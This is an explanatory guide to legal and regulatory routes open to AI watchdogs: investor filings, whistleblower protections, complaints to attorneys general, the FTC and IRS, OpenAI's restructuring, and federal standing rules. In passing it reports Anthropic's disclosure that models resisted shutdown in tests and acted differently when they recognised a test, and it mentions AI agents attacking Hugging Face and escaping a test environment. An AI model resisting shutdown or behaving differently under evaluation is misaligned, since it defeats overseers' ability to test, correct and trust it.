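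Under California's SB 53, the public can't use records requests to obtain the critical safety incident reports that developers send to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office can pass the reports to legislators, the governor and federal agencies, so an advocacy organisation can press those officials to ask questions. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office, but doing so doesn't give them access to the developer's report.

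### Reading what companies tell investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the public must file a registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic filed one publicly on 26 October 2026. SpaceX, which owns xAI, has also published a prospectus. Anyone can read these filings for free, and companies have a strong reason to write them carefully.

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares can sue if the registration statement for those shares misstated an important fact or left out one needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, whereas SB 53 is more lenient about honest mistakes. The SEC doesn't vouch for the contents of these filings. Anthropic had to state on the cover of its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that the SEC had not "passed upon the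 accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus.

Only investors can bring this claim, though, so a watchdog that owned no shares could send its evidence to the SEC but could not sue. The claim also compensates investors for a fall in the share price, and a serious risk to public safety can have little effect on that price.

Companies must disclose the main risks to an investment, and Anthropic spent 93 of the 335 pages in its IPO prospectus on them, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (2026). The first of the 88 risk factors is that Anthropic's models "have in the past behaved, and may in the future behave" in unintended ways, as quoted in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Anthropic had reason to include the words "have in the past", because US courts have allowed investors to sue companies that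 described a risk as hypothetical when it had already happened.

NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom* reported Anthropic's disclosure that models had tried to resist shutdown in tests, and that some behaved differently when they appeared to recognise a test. In a September draft, Anthropic called this awareness "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). An advocacy group can quote that admission whenever the company cites a clean test result as proof that a model is safe. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* noted that Anthropic also conceded that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

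Some of the numbers concern claims that outsiders could not previously check. Mint reported that Claude wrote 90% of contributions to Anthropic's code in September, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Neither figure measures how much faster the research goes, because more code doesn't mean proportionally more progress. Anthropic also estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service.

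Gaps in a filing are just as useful to a monitor. Wang and Soni found no figure for safety research spending in the September draft, although Anthropic had separately disclosed that safety took about 6% of its AI research computing in one sample week in July. The October filing left out third-quarter financial results and the amounts in a table of contractual obligations. Anthropic supplied most of this on 2 November, according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*, but still left a measure of its most recent revenue blank.

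Zvi Mowshowitz, who had also read Anthropic's August risk report closely, complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company played down the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The criticism is fair, and it applies to the S-1 form as well as the company. A list of 88 things that might go wrong, without probabilities, protects Anthropic from lawsuits, but readers learn little from it about which ones worry the company's staff.

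Monitors can compare versions of these filings as they do versions of safety frameworks. Companies often submit confidential drafts, which become public before the sale. The SEC later releases its staff's questions and the company's replies. A listed company must file quarterly and annual reports, and disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors.

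### Employees and former employees

Only an insider is likely to know that a developer skipped a test or that a published number is wrong. The law protects some insiders who report this, but mostly when they report to the government or their own managers.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers who work on critical safety risks | A specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and certain colleagues |
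| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | Suspected breaches of law | Government bodies, managers or internal investigators |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies and their contractors | Suspected fraud on shareholders and related offences | Federal agencies, Congress or managers |
| Dodd-Frank Act | Anyone who reports in writing to the SEC | Possible breaches of securities law | The SEC |

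SB 53's whistleblower protections cover reports of some dangers even when no law has been broken, which is important because few laws govern how a company trains a model. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These rules don't cover contractors or employees in unrelated jobs. In May 2026, Connecticut's governor signed an act with its own protections for frontier-model whistleblowers, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026).

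The two federal laws in the table protect people who report financial wrongdoing, so an engineer worried about a dangerous model would have to show how the company had misled its investors. That becomes easier once a developer has made detailed safety statements in a prospectus. Dodd-Frank also offers a reward of 10% to 30% of the money collected when a tip leads to penalties above $1 million. In 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would directly protect people who report AI dangers.

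These protections do little if employees have signed them away. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had threatened departing staff with the loss of their vested shares unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice and released former employees from the promise. In July, the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had alleged in a complaint to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up their right to whistleblower rewards. An SEC rule forbids companies, whether private or listed, from using agreements to obstruct reports to the agency. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

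The table's last column does not list advocacy groups, so an employee who sends the same file to the attorney general and to the Midas Project may be protected only for the disclosure to the attorney general. A responsible group tells a source this before accepting any documents and offers to find them a lawyer. Whistleblower Aid, for example, represented Frances Haugen, who took Facebook's internal research to the SEC and the press in 2021. AIWI and LASST also support whistleblowers at AI companies.

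Lawyers can also offer sources who share confidential information two protections that an activist without a law licence can't. Federal law gives people immunity when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or an official, solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. Conversations with a lawyer for legal advice are usually privileged too.

Most practical precautions limit the traces a source leaves. In 2017 Reality Winner, a US intelligence contractor, mailed a secret report to The Intercept, which showed the government a copy to check that it was real. Creases in the copy suggested that someone had printed the report. Investigators found that six people had, and that one of them, Winner, had contacted The Intercept from a work computer. A source at an AI company faces at least as much logging, and the company may give each team a slightly different version of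 a document to trace leaks.

Sources should contact the group from a personal device, through an encrypted service such as Signal or SecureDrop, and never over their employer's network. The group should keep the original file offline, limit who sees it, and avoid publishing it or showing it to the company. It's safer to use the file as a lead and confirm what it shows through another source.

A group that publishes leaked records also has to protect itself. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally recorded call about a public matter, because the host had played no part in the recording. A group that urges an employee to copy files loses much of that defence, and publishing a trade secret can bring a lawsuit even if the group did not ask for the secret. A group also should not promise a source complete anonymity. In 2006 a California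 appeals court stopped Apple from identifying the sources of websites that had reported on an unreleased product, because the law protecting journalists covered the websites too. A watchdog that regularly publishes its own reporting could make the same argument, but one that only lobbies and sues probably could not.

### How much should stay secret

There are good reasons to withhold some of this material. A full account of how a model escaped its testing environment could help someone repeat the attack. A list of trusted partners would show thieves whose systems to break into to steal a powerful hacking model. Developers can also train their models on published test questions, which makes the tests useless. The White House has argued that tests related to national security could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could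 be using AI framework*. Companies may also share less with a voluntary programme if they expect their files to become public a few months later.

These arguments are much stronger for the contents of a test than for the rules around it, and Protect Democracy did not ask for the classified benchmarks. It is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing which statute the government relies on, or how a company applies to become a trusted partner. Keeping the rules private also favours the large developers that have seen them over smaller ones that have not. Aya Ibrahim also objected, in the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, that nobody outside can judge whether the tests are any good when neither the framework nor the evaluations are public.

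Redaction deals with many of the real dangers of disclosure, provided that someone other than the redactor can check it. In FOIA cases, a judge can read the withheld pages privately and order the agency to release any it had no good reason to withhold. OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face attack is some evidence that detailed disclosure is practical. About six weeks after the attack, it published a 37-page technical report, and the same day two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis of around 1,300 transcripts of the AI agents' work. But OpenAI had invited both groups, and another company could choose not to invite anyone.

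Sharing the full record only with a regulator keeps secrets safer and gives the facts to someone who can act on them. SB 53 does this with incident reports. But outsiders can't tell whether the regulator has read a report, let alone responded to it. This compromise would achieve nothing in Protect Democracy's case, because the government already has the documents and the group wants to examine the government's own conduct.

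## Asking attorneys general and regulators to act

A group that has found a possible breach often takes it to a public official before considering a lawsuit. Anyone can complain, even if the breach did not harm them, and a complaint takes little more than the staff time to write it. If the official investigates, the company may have to hand over documents and send executives to answer questions under oath, often well before a private plaintiff would reach discovery. In October 2026, for example, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each. It wanted documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*.

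In return, the group loses control of the case. The official decides whether to investigate, what to ask for and when to settle.

### Choosing an official and writing the complaint

The choice of official depends mainly on which law the company may have broken.

| Official | Suitable complaint | What the official can do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| State attorney general | A charity has misused its assets, or a company has misled consumers or broken SB 53 | Demand documents and testimony, sue, or agree terms with the company | Has no duty to act, and may set priorities with voters in mind |
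| FTC | A company has deceived consumers or treated them unfairly | Demand documents and testimony, and seek orders against the practice; a first offence often brings no fine | Has little power over genuine charities, and the president chooses its chair |
| Internal Revenue Service (IRS) | A charity is enriching insiders or serving private interests | Audit the charity, tax improper payments to insiders, or remove its tax exemption | Must keep taxpayers' affairs secret, even from the person who complained |

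The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. A broken promise in a safety framework is a weak basis for a deception complaint, because few people read these documents before subscribing to a chatbot. The complaint would be stronger if the company had made the same promise in an advert.

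Members of the public can also report a company through the FTC's website. The agency keeps these reports in a database called Consumer Sentinel and uses them to decide where to investigate, but it doesn't respond to each one. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* found about 200 reports on large AI companies, including some about poor customer service.

A watchdog that wants lawyers at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to consider a legal argument writes a complaint that resembles a lawsuit. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, did this in October 2024. *In re OpenAI* (EPIC, 2024) alleges in numbered paragraphs that OpenAI violated Section 5 of the FTC Act and also gave other businesses the means to do so. EPIC asked the FTC to investigate and to secure an injunction.

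A usable complaint saves the official much of the early work. It shows that the official has authority over the company, gives facts that anyone can check, connects them to each part of the legal test and specifies what the official should do. A good model is the 29-page *Petition for Attorney General Action* (Blackwell, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025), which a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI sent to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. The coalition took its facts mostly from news reports, tax filings and OpenAI's website. It quoted the state law that lets Bonta demand documents and sworn testimony when he investigates a charity.

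The coalition also addressed the objection that OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. Delaware law governs the nonprofit's internal affairs, such as its bylaws, but the coalition argued that California had the closer connection to the nonprofit's assets because OpenAI had always had its headquarters there.

### Charitable trusts and who can enforce them

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its founding certificate "irrevocably dedicated" its property to charitable purposes. Under California law, a corporation organised for charity holds its assets in a charitable trust, so it must use them for its stated purposes and can't divert them to private benefit.

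A charity can't freely switch to a different good cause. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), a California appeals court stopped a corporation that had long run a hospital from spending the hospital's assets on medical clinics. The court held that it didn't matter whether the clinics were a good idea. By the same reasoning, a nonprofit that exists to make advanced AI safe can't simply start funding schools.

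An ordinary trust has named beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustee misuses the money. A charitable trust benefits the public, so the attorney general has the main responsibility for enforcing the trust. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit as "all of humanity". Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, therefore represents people worldwide in this matter, although only Delaware voters elect her.

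California's nonprofit law also allows suits by some insiders, including a charity's directors and officers, and by "relators", private people who bring a case in the public's name with the attorney general's permission. Applicants submit a proposed complaint with supporting facts and legal arguments, and normally pay for the case themselves. The attorney general keeps control of the case and can end it at any stage. Relator status solves the standing problem for a small group, but only if the attorney general agrees that the case is worth bringing. It works best when the attorney general supports a case but lacks the staff to pursue it.

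### What OpenAI's critics asked for

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to put its whole business under a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. In Delaware, the directors of such a company must balance that purpose against shareholders' returns and the interests of people the company affects, but only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors who fail to do this. OpenAI's nonprofit would have become a separate charity for health care, education and science, with no control over the AI business. The attorneys general would also have lost most of their influence over the business, since they supervise charities and could act on the company only through the nonprofit.

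Around 60 leaders of California nonprofits, unions and foundations signed the coalition's petition of 9 April 2025. They began their argument with 2019, when OpenAI moved its staff and technology from the nonprofit to a for-profit subsidiary. They accepted that this was technically lawful, because the nonprofit's board still controlled the subsidiary. But when the board tried to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, investors helped reverse the decision. The coalition took this as proof that the board could no longer protect the charity's assets. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees had also threatened to leave, so the episode is weaker evidence of investor control than the coalition suggested.

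Blackwell and colleagues asked Bonta to investigate using forensic accounting and to sue. They wanted a court to stop the restructuring until he had resolved their concerns. They also wanted the charitable assets transferred to charities free of OpenAI's influence. They wanted those assets valued at no less than the $97.4 billion that a group led by Elon Musk had offered for them. They cited the 1990s, when California regulators required nonprofit health providers that became for-profit companies to fund independent foundations.

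OpenAI (2025) replied in May that it complied with the law and that many of the coalition's arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

Two weeks after the petition, former OpenAI employees and outside experts published their own letter to the attorneys general, calling the plan a "palpable threat" to the nonprofit's mission (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). The signatories included the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Oliver Hart, both Nobel laureates. Lawyers from LASST and Encode worked on the campaign, called Not For Private Gain.

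The letter writers added inside knowledge of why OpenAI's founders had chosen a nonprofit, and they worried about a different loss to the public. The coalition mainly wanted to move the charity's wealth out of OpenAI's reach, while the letter writers wanted the nonprofit to keep its power over the company. Their reason was that a rich charity that funds hospitals can't stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model. The two aims are hard to combine unless the independent charity also takes control of the company.

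On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The letter writers sent a second letter a week later, arguing that the new plan still fell short.

### What the attorneys general required

Bonta and Jennings were in a strong position to bargain, because up to half of a $40 billion investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on the restructuring. In late October 2025, both conditionally agreed not to object to it. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains California's terms, and Delaware's are similar. The table compares both sets with what the critics had wanted.

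| Demand | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An investigation with forensic accounting | Coalition | Both offices reviewed the plan, and Delaware hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis; California's agreement includes no accounting |
| A lawsuit to stop the restructuring | Coalition | Neither official sued |
| At least $97.4 billion for the charitable assets | Coalition | The nonprofit received about 26% of the company, worth some $130 billion, and a right to more shares if their value rises tenfold within 15 years; it lost its claim to profits above the old caps on investors' returns |
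| Transfer of the assets to independent charities | Coalition | The existing nonprofit kept them, and nearly all its directors also sit on the company's board |
| Mission ahead of profit | Letter writers | Directors must consider only the mission in safety and security decisions, but not in other decisions |
| Nonprofit control of the company | Letter writers | The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release; it no longer manages the business |
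| Nonprofit control of artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) | Letter writers | No special right, only the powers in the row above |
| OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious rival close to building such AI | Letter writers | The company must publish the charter that contains the promise, but the promise is not in its certificate of incorporation |

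The letter writers got more of what they wanted than the coalition did. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result a substantial improvement on the original plan, though still contrary to the charity's mission. The $130 billion is more than the coalition's minimum, but that doesn't prove the price was fair, because OpenAI has not published enough about the old profit caps or the new share rights for outsiders to compare them.

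The nonprofit's control over the board is also limited, because other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If every share carries one vote and the nonprofit votes its 26% against removal, the other shareholders would need about 90% of the remaining shares. Removal is therefore unlikely for now, but it will become easier if the nonprofit's stake shrinks.

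Not For Private Gain also raised a concern about the nonprofit's right to extra shares if OpenAI's value rises tenfold by a deadline. The nonprofit's own committee decides whether a model is too dangerous to release, and delaying a release for safety could cost the nonprofit a great deal of money.

It is hard to say how much the petitioners influenced any of this. Jennings began her review on 9 October 2024, six months before the petition, in response to news of OpenAI's plans. Bonta's investigation was also under way by the time of the petition, and the coalition attributed it to concerns that its members and others had raised earlier. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, two of the petitioners, Aguilar and Bracy (2026), later took credit for his involvement. The Delaware Department of Justice credits the two attorneys general with prompting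 OpenAI's change of plan in May.

### How the states check compliance

Senior company staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. At least once a year, the company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission. OpenAI has to give Bonta 21 days' written notice before it changes the company's mission, lets control of the company pass to someone else, weakens the nonprofit's power to appoint directors or moves its headquarters out of California. He can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review such a change. A San Francisco court would settle any dispute.

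These are better checks than most outside monitors can get, but Bonta still relies heavily on what OpenAI tells him. The agreement states that he based his decision on information from the company. The company's own board decides which of its directors count as independent. A September 2024 document setting out the safety committee's powers was still private when the agreement came out. Not For Private Gain urged the attorneys general to require written records, made at the time, of how the committee reached its decisions.

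Outsiders can check some of the terms. By October 2026, for example, the nonprofit needed at least two directors who were not on the company's board, and anyone can compare the two lists of names. Not For Private Gain suggested watching whether the nonprofit hired a chief executive other than Altman and gave the safety committee full-time staff. But the agreement is only between OpenAI and the attorney general, so a watchdog that finds a breach would probably have to complain to Bonta again. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, he could use a quarterly meeting to ask what the safety committee had known, but he would not have to publish the answer.

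### The tax complaint

In July 2025, while the attorneys general were still negotiating, the Midas Project complained to the IRS about OpenAI. A tax-exempt charity must operate for charitable purposes and must not let its earnings benefit insiders. According to TipRanks, the Midas Project alleged that Altman could profit from OpenAI's deals with companies in which he had invested. It also listed other board members' business interests. Bret Taylor's company resells OpenAI's models, Adam D'Angelo's company is a customer, and Adebayo Ogunlesi's firm owns data centres that gain value as demand for AI grows.

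These ties are good reasons to investigate, but they don't prove a violation. A director's company can buy from a charity at a fair price, so the IRS would need to find that an insider had received an improper benefit. The contracts that could show this are private.

The IRS was probably the least promising of the three enforcers for changing how OpenAI behaves. Federal law generally forbids it to disclose what it does with a complaint, so the public would normally learn the outcome only if the nonprofit lost its tax exemption. Losing the exemption would increase the nonprofit's taxes without giving anyone more control over the safety of OpenAI's models. The complaint was more immediately useful for putting the board's conflicts of interest on the public record during the negotiations.

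### The FTC's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). It sent demands for documents two weeks later. On 26 October it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

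The FTC has not publicly credited any outside group's complaint, and the main news reports mention none. EPIC's request almost two years earlier for an investigation of OpenAI under the same law is weak evidence of influence, because Section 5 is the FTC's usual basis for consumer cases. The Hugging Face attack doesn't explain the start of the investigation either. A person with knowledge of the inquiry told the New York Times, whose report appears in The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, that the agency had taken early steps before OpenAI disclosed the attack.

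In March 2023, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group, asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI. That summer, the agency sent the company a 20-page letter with questions about its security and use of personal data. The complaint may have prompted the letter, but the FTC did not publicly say so.

### What petitioners risk by relying on officials

Officials can ignore even a well-founded complaint. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that courts generally can't review a federal agency's decision not to take enforcement action. State attorneys general have similar discretion, and Bonta's office would not say whether it was investigating the Midas Project's GPT-5.3-Codex allegation. Attorneys general seem more willing to act when identifiable users say a product harmed them. Several states began investigating possible harm to OpenAI's users in June 2026 (Condon,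 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*), and eight sued the company that October.

An official who does act may have political reasons that the petitioners don't share. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, also co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, and a senior FTC official tied the investigation to winning the race for superintelligence. The official added that the agency was not telling the companies to stop, according to ChannelNews' *La FTC ouvre une enquête sur OpenAI, Anthropic et les laboratoires d'IA*. A group that wants slower development can't count on the FTC to pursue that goal.

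Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. Curi thought the FTC's demand for testimony from Anthropic's executives appeared to confirm this. But people at other AI companies received demands too, so the demand alone doesn't show that the FTC singled Anthropic out.

Investigations can also reach organisations the petitioners would rather protect. The FTC was expected to examine the model evaluator METR, according to NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*. A small organisation could spend much of its time answering a demand for documents that a large developer's legal department can handle easily.

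Officials may also settle for less than the petitioners wanted, as Bonta and Jennings did. According to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*, critics of their agreements said the nonprofit was only "nominally" in control and the for-profit company could end up making the decisions. The lawyer for Musk, who was already suing OpenAI, also condemned the settlement. By July 2026 Aguilar and Bracy were calling on the Securities and Exchange Commission to get involved.

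The attorneys general have a good answer to some of this criticism. Private groups can hold out for everything they want because they don't bear the consequences of losing in court. An attorney general who sued and lost might have ended up with no safety committee, no notice of changes and a weaker claim over the next charity that tried to convert. Someone also had to choose between the coalition's aims and the letter writers', and the two attorneys general, as elected officials, had more right to make that choice than either self-appointed group.

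However, that mandate comes from the voters of one state. California's agreement opens with several paragraphs about jobs, growth and tax revenue, and its first term keeps OpenAI's headquarters in California. This helps Bonta supervise the company, but it also benefits Californians in ways that it doesn't benefit the rest of humanity, whom the charity is also meant to serve. Voters could remove an attorney general who accepted too weak a settlement, but they would struggle to judge the settlement while the regular meetings with OpenAI are private.

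## Suing in US federal court: what an organisation must show

A group that sues a developer directly doesn't have to wait for an official to act. But before a federal judge considers whether the developer broke the law, the group must show that it has standing. Article III of the US Constitution lets federal courts decide only "Cases" and "Controversies", and the Supreme Court has long held that objecting to someone else's conduct is not enough to create one.

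### The test and the two routes

A plaintiff must show that it has an injury in fact (a concrete, personal harm that is present or imminent), that the defendant probably caused or will cause it, and that a court order would probably redress it. A plaintiff who wants an injunction must show that future injury is likely, so past harm alone isn't enough.

Suppose a developer skips a safety test it had promised to run, and its model later leaks a clinic's patient records. The clinic has a concrete injury, which it can trace to the developer if the test would have caught the flaw, and damages would compensate it. A watchdog that noticed the missing test months earlier has no injury.

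An organisation can pass this test through harm to itself (organisational standing) or harm to its members (associational standing). The Supreme Court set out the conditions for associational standing in *Hunt v. Washington State Apple Advertising Commission* (1977). At least one member must be able to sue alone, the case must relate to the organisation's purpose, and neither the claim nor the remedy may require individual members to take part.

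A group with no members fails the first condition, because it has nobody whose injury it can rely on. Calling its newsletter subscribers "members" is unlikely to help, because subscribers to a typical AI watchdog have no say in who runs it. The apple commission had no formal members either, but the Court treated apple growers as members because they elected and funded it.

A large membership doesn't guarantee standing. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington let the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, establish standing with statistics. The disputed rule gave each person roughly a 1 in 200,000 chance of skin cancer, so two to four of the group's nearly half a million members would probably develop it. Three years later, in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute*, the Supreme Court rejected this kind of reasoning and required organisations to identify specific members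 who face harm. So even a group with a million members would struggle to sue over a small chance that a model will cause a catastrophe.

### Why paying to oppose something is not an injury

Groups without members have often relied on the diversion-of-resources argument. The U.S. Supreme Court made that argument much weaker in *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). The FDA had relaxed its rules on mifepristone, an abortion drug, in 2016 and 2021. Several doctors and four medical associations that opposed abortion sued, but none of them prescribed or used the drug.

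The associations claimed that the FDA had forced them to study the drug's risks themselves, draft petitions and educate the public, diverting resources from their other priorities. An AI watchdog could make almost the same claim if a developer weakened its safety framework and the group's staff spent two months analysing the change.

All nine justices rejected the argument. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by paying to gather information and campaign against what the defendant did. Otherwise, he reasoned, any organisation could challenge almost any federal policy it disliked by spending a single dollar opposing it. The organisation must already have been injured when it decides how to respond.

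The associations had relied on *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982). In that case, Housing Opportunities Made Equal (HOME) ran a counselling service for people on low and moderate incomes who were looking for homes. A property company gave HOME's black employees false information about which apartments were available. HOME had to spend money identifying and counteracting the discrimination, and many lower courts later treated such spending as an injury in its own right.

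The U.S. Supreme Court held that those courts had misread *Havens*. HOME could sue because the false information had impaired a service it already provided, much as a manufacturer injures a retailer by selling it defective goods. Kavanaugh called *Havens* "an unusual case" and refused to extend it.

The associations also complained that the FDA was not properly collecting and sharing information about the drug. Kavanaugh noted that they had not claimed an informational injury, which is the harm of being denied information to which one is legally entitled. They also had not cited a federal law requiring the FDA to give the public that information on request. A group that can cite such a law has a better argument for standing.

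Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but questioned associational standing. He pointed out that AARP, which represents older Americans, could sue on behalf of its almost 38 million members because one of them was injured, although AARP itself would have no injury for a court to redress. No other justice joined his opinion, so groups can still sue on behalf of their members for now.

### The Ninth Circuit tightens its rule

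The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court for California, where most frontier developers are based, and eight other western states. For decades it was unusually generous to advocacy groups, letting them sue if a defendant had frustrated their mission and they had diverted resources in response. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommate.com* (2012), for example, it let a housing group sue a website over discriminatory adverts because the group had investigated the site and run an education campaign. An AI watchdog could have qualified to sue in almost the same way.

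On 7 August 2026, eleven Ninth Circuit judges overruled the standing analysis in *Roommate.com* and six other cases. They did so in *Arizona Alliance for Retired Americans v. Mayes*, in which three groups that encourage voting had sued Arizona officials. A new state law required counties to cancel a voter's registration if the voter had registered in another county. The groups feared that officials would cancel the new registration instead of the old one. They said they would have to spend time asking voters about past registrations and helping to cancel them to prevent this.

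All eleven judges agreed that the groups lacked standing to challenge this rule. An organisation must now show that the conduct it objects to directly affects and interferes with its core activities. Diverting resources can be evidence of an injury but is not itself an injury.

Judge Anthony Johnstone, writing for six of the judges, found the groups' fear too speculative. Under Arizona's existing procedures, officials were supposed to cancel only the old registration, and the groups conceded that they had no evidence of officials doing anything else. The retirees' alliance also tried to sue on behalf of its members, but it had not identified one whose current registration had been cancelled.

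The groups did have standing to challenge another provision, which made it a crime to give a "mechanism for voting" to someone registered in another state, because their own staff faced a credible threat of prosecution. The judges accepted this although they thought the groups had probably misread the law. By the same logic, a watchdog could probably challenge a law that criminalised its own tests of AI models, but that suit would be against the government and would not check a developer.

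Judge Daniel Bress, joined by four colleagues, would have gone further and denied the voting groups standing even if they had strong evidence that officials were going to cancel the wrong registrations. He reasoned that the voters would suffer that harm, while the groups would just have more of the work they were created to do. He compared them to a law firm specialising in oil and gas, which could not challenge a new drilling rule just because its lawyers would need more hours to advise their clients.

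Bress also read *Havens* more narrowly. The Fair Housing Act gave every "person", including an organisation, a right not to be lied to because of race about which homes were available. The property company had violated HOME's own right, whereas most advocacy groups complain about the treatment of others.

The disagreement could decide cases about AI. For example, a charity that runs an advice line for benefits claimants might see its calls double after a developer's update makes a popular chatbot give wrong answers about eligibility. Under Johnstone's opinion, the charity could argue that the update interferes with its core service, especially if callers can no longer get through. Bress would probably say that the charity is only doing more of its usual work for injured third parties. Johnstone reasonably declined to settle such questions before a case raises them, but that leaves groups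 unsure whether an expensive lawsuit will survive.

### Hunt v. OpenAI

Tamlyn Hunt, a public policy lawyer in Hawaii with several years' experience in AI policy, represented himself when he sued OpenAI in May 2025. He sought an injunction to keep its products out of the state until it could demonstrate comprehensive safety measures. He brought claims under state law, including defective design and failure to warn. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, Hunt agreed with a newspaper columnist that no level of government had a realistic plan for managing the risks of AI.

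In September 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc*. The judge pointed to the repeated use of "could" and "may" in Hunt's complaint, which said, for instance, that professional jobs "could" disappear and that AI systems "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture. The judge found these harms too speculative, and too general because Hunt had not explained how they would affect him differently from anyone else in Hawaii.

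Hunt argued that his specialised knowledge of AI safety and his sustained advocacy gave him a personal stake. He cited decisions in which, he said, Hawaii's supreme court had accepted that kind of argument. The judge answered that federal courts apply a stricter rule and that expertise doesn't meet it. This is a problem for watchdogs, because expertise is often the main thing that distinguishes them from the rest of the public.

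The judge also doubted that an injunction would help, because other companies with comparable AI systems could keep operating in Hawaii. Hunt cited *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court let a state challenge the federal government's failure to regulate greenhouse gases, even though it was unclear how far regulation would reduce warming. The judge replied that Congress had authorised such challenges, whereas no statute gave Hunt a similar right.

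This part of the ruling is a serious obstacle for anyone suing over AI risk in general, but it should matter less to someone suing over a specific harm. If ChatGPT had exposed Hunt's private data, an order against OpenAI would have helped him, whatever its rivals were doing.

The judge let Hunt amend every claim except one, which relied on duties that only the state owes. Hunt filed a new complaint and again asked for an injunction, and on 9 October the judge ordered OpenAI to respond, according to Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI’s Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025). A week later, Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man’s Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025) reported that OpenAI had repeated its argument that possible future harms are not an injury and that an injunction would not redress them. The judge had not ruled on the new request by then. The September order doesn't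 bind other judges, but an organisation has to pass the same test that Hunt failed.

### Three imagined plaintiffs

The following cases are hypothetical, and the results are analysis, not settled law.

An advocacy group with no members would almost certainly lack standing to sue a developer for removing a promise from its safety framework, even if the group had spent $200,000 responding with a report, a petition and a public campaign, and had cancelled a planned project to pay for them. The same kinds of spending did not establish standing in *Hippocratic Medicine*, and the claim would fail under both opinions in the Ninth Circuit. The cancelled project wouldn't help, because the group chose to cancel it. Showing that the developer had broken SB 53 wouldn't help either.

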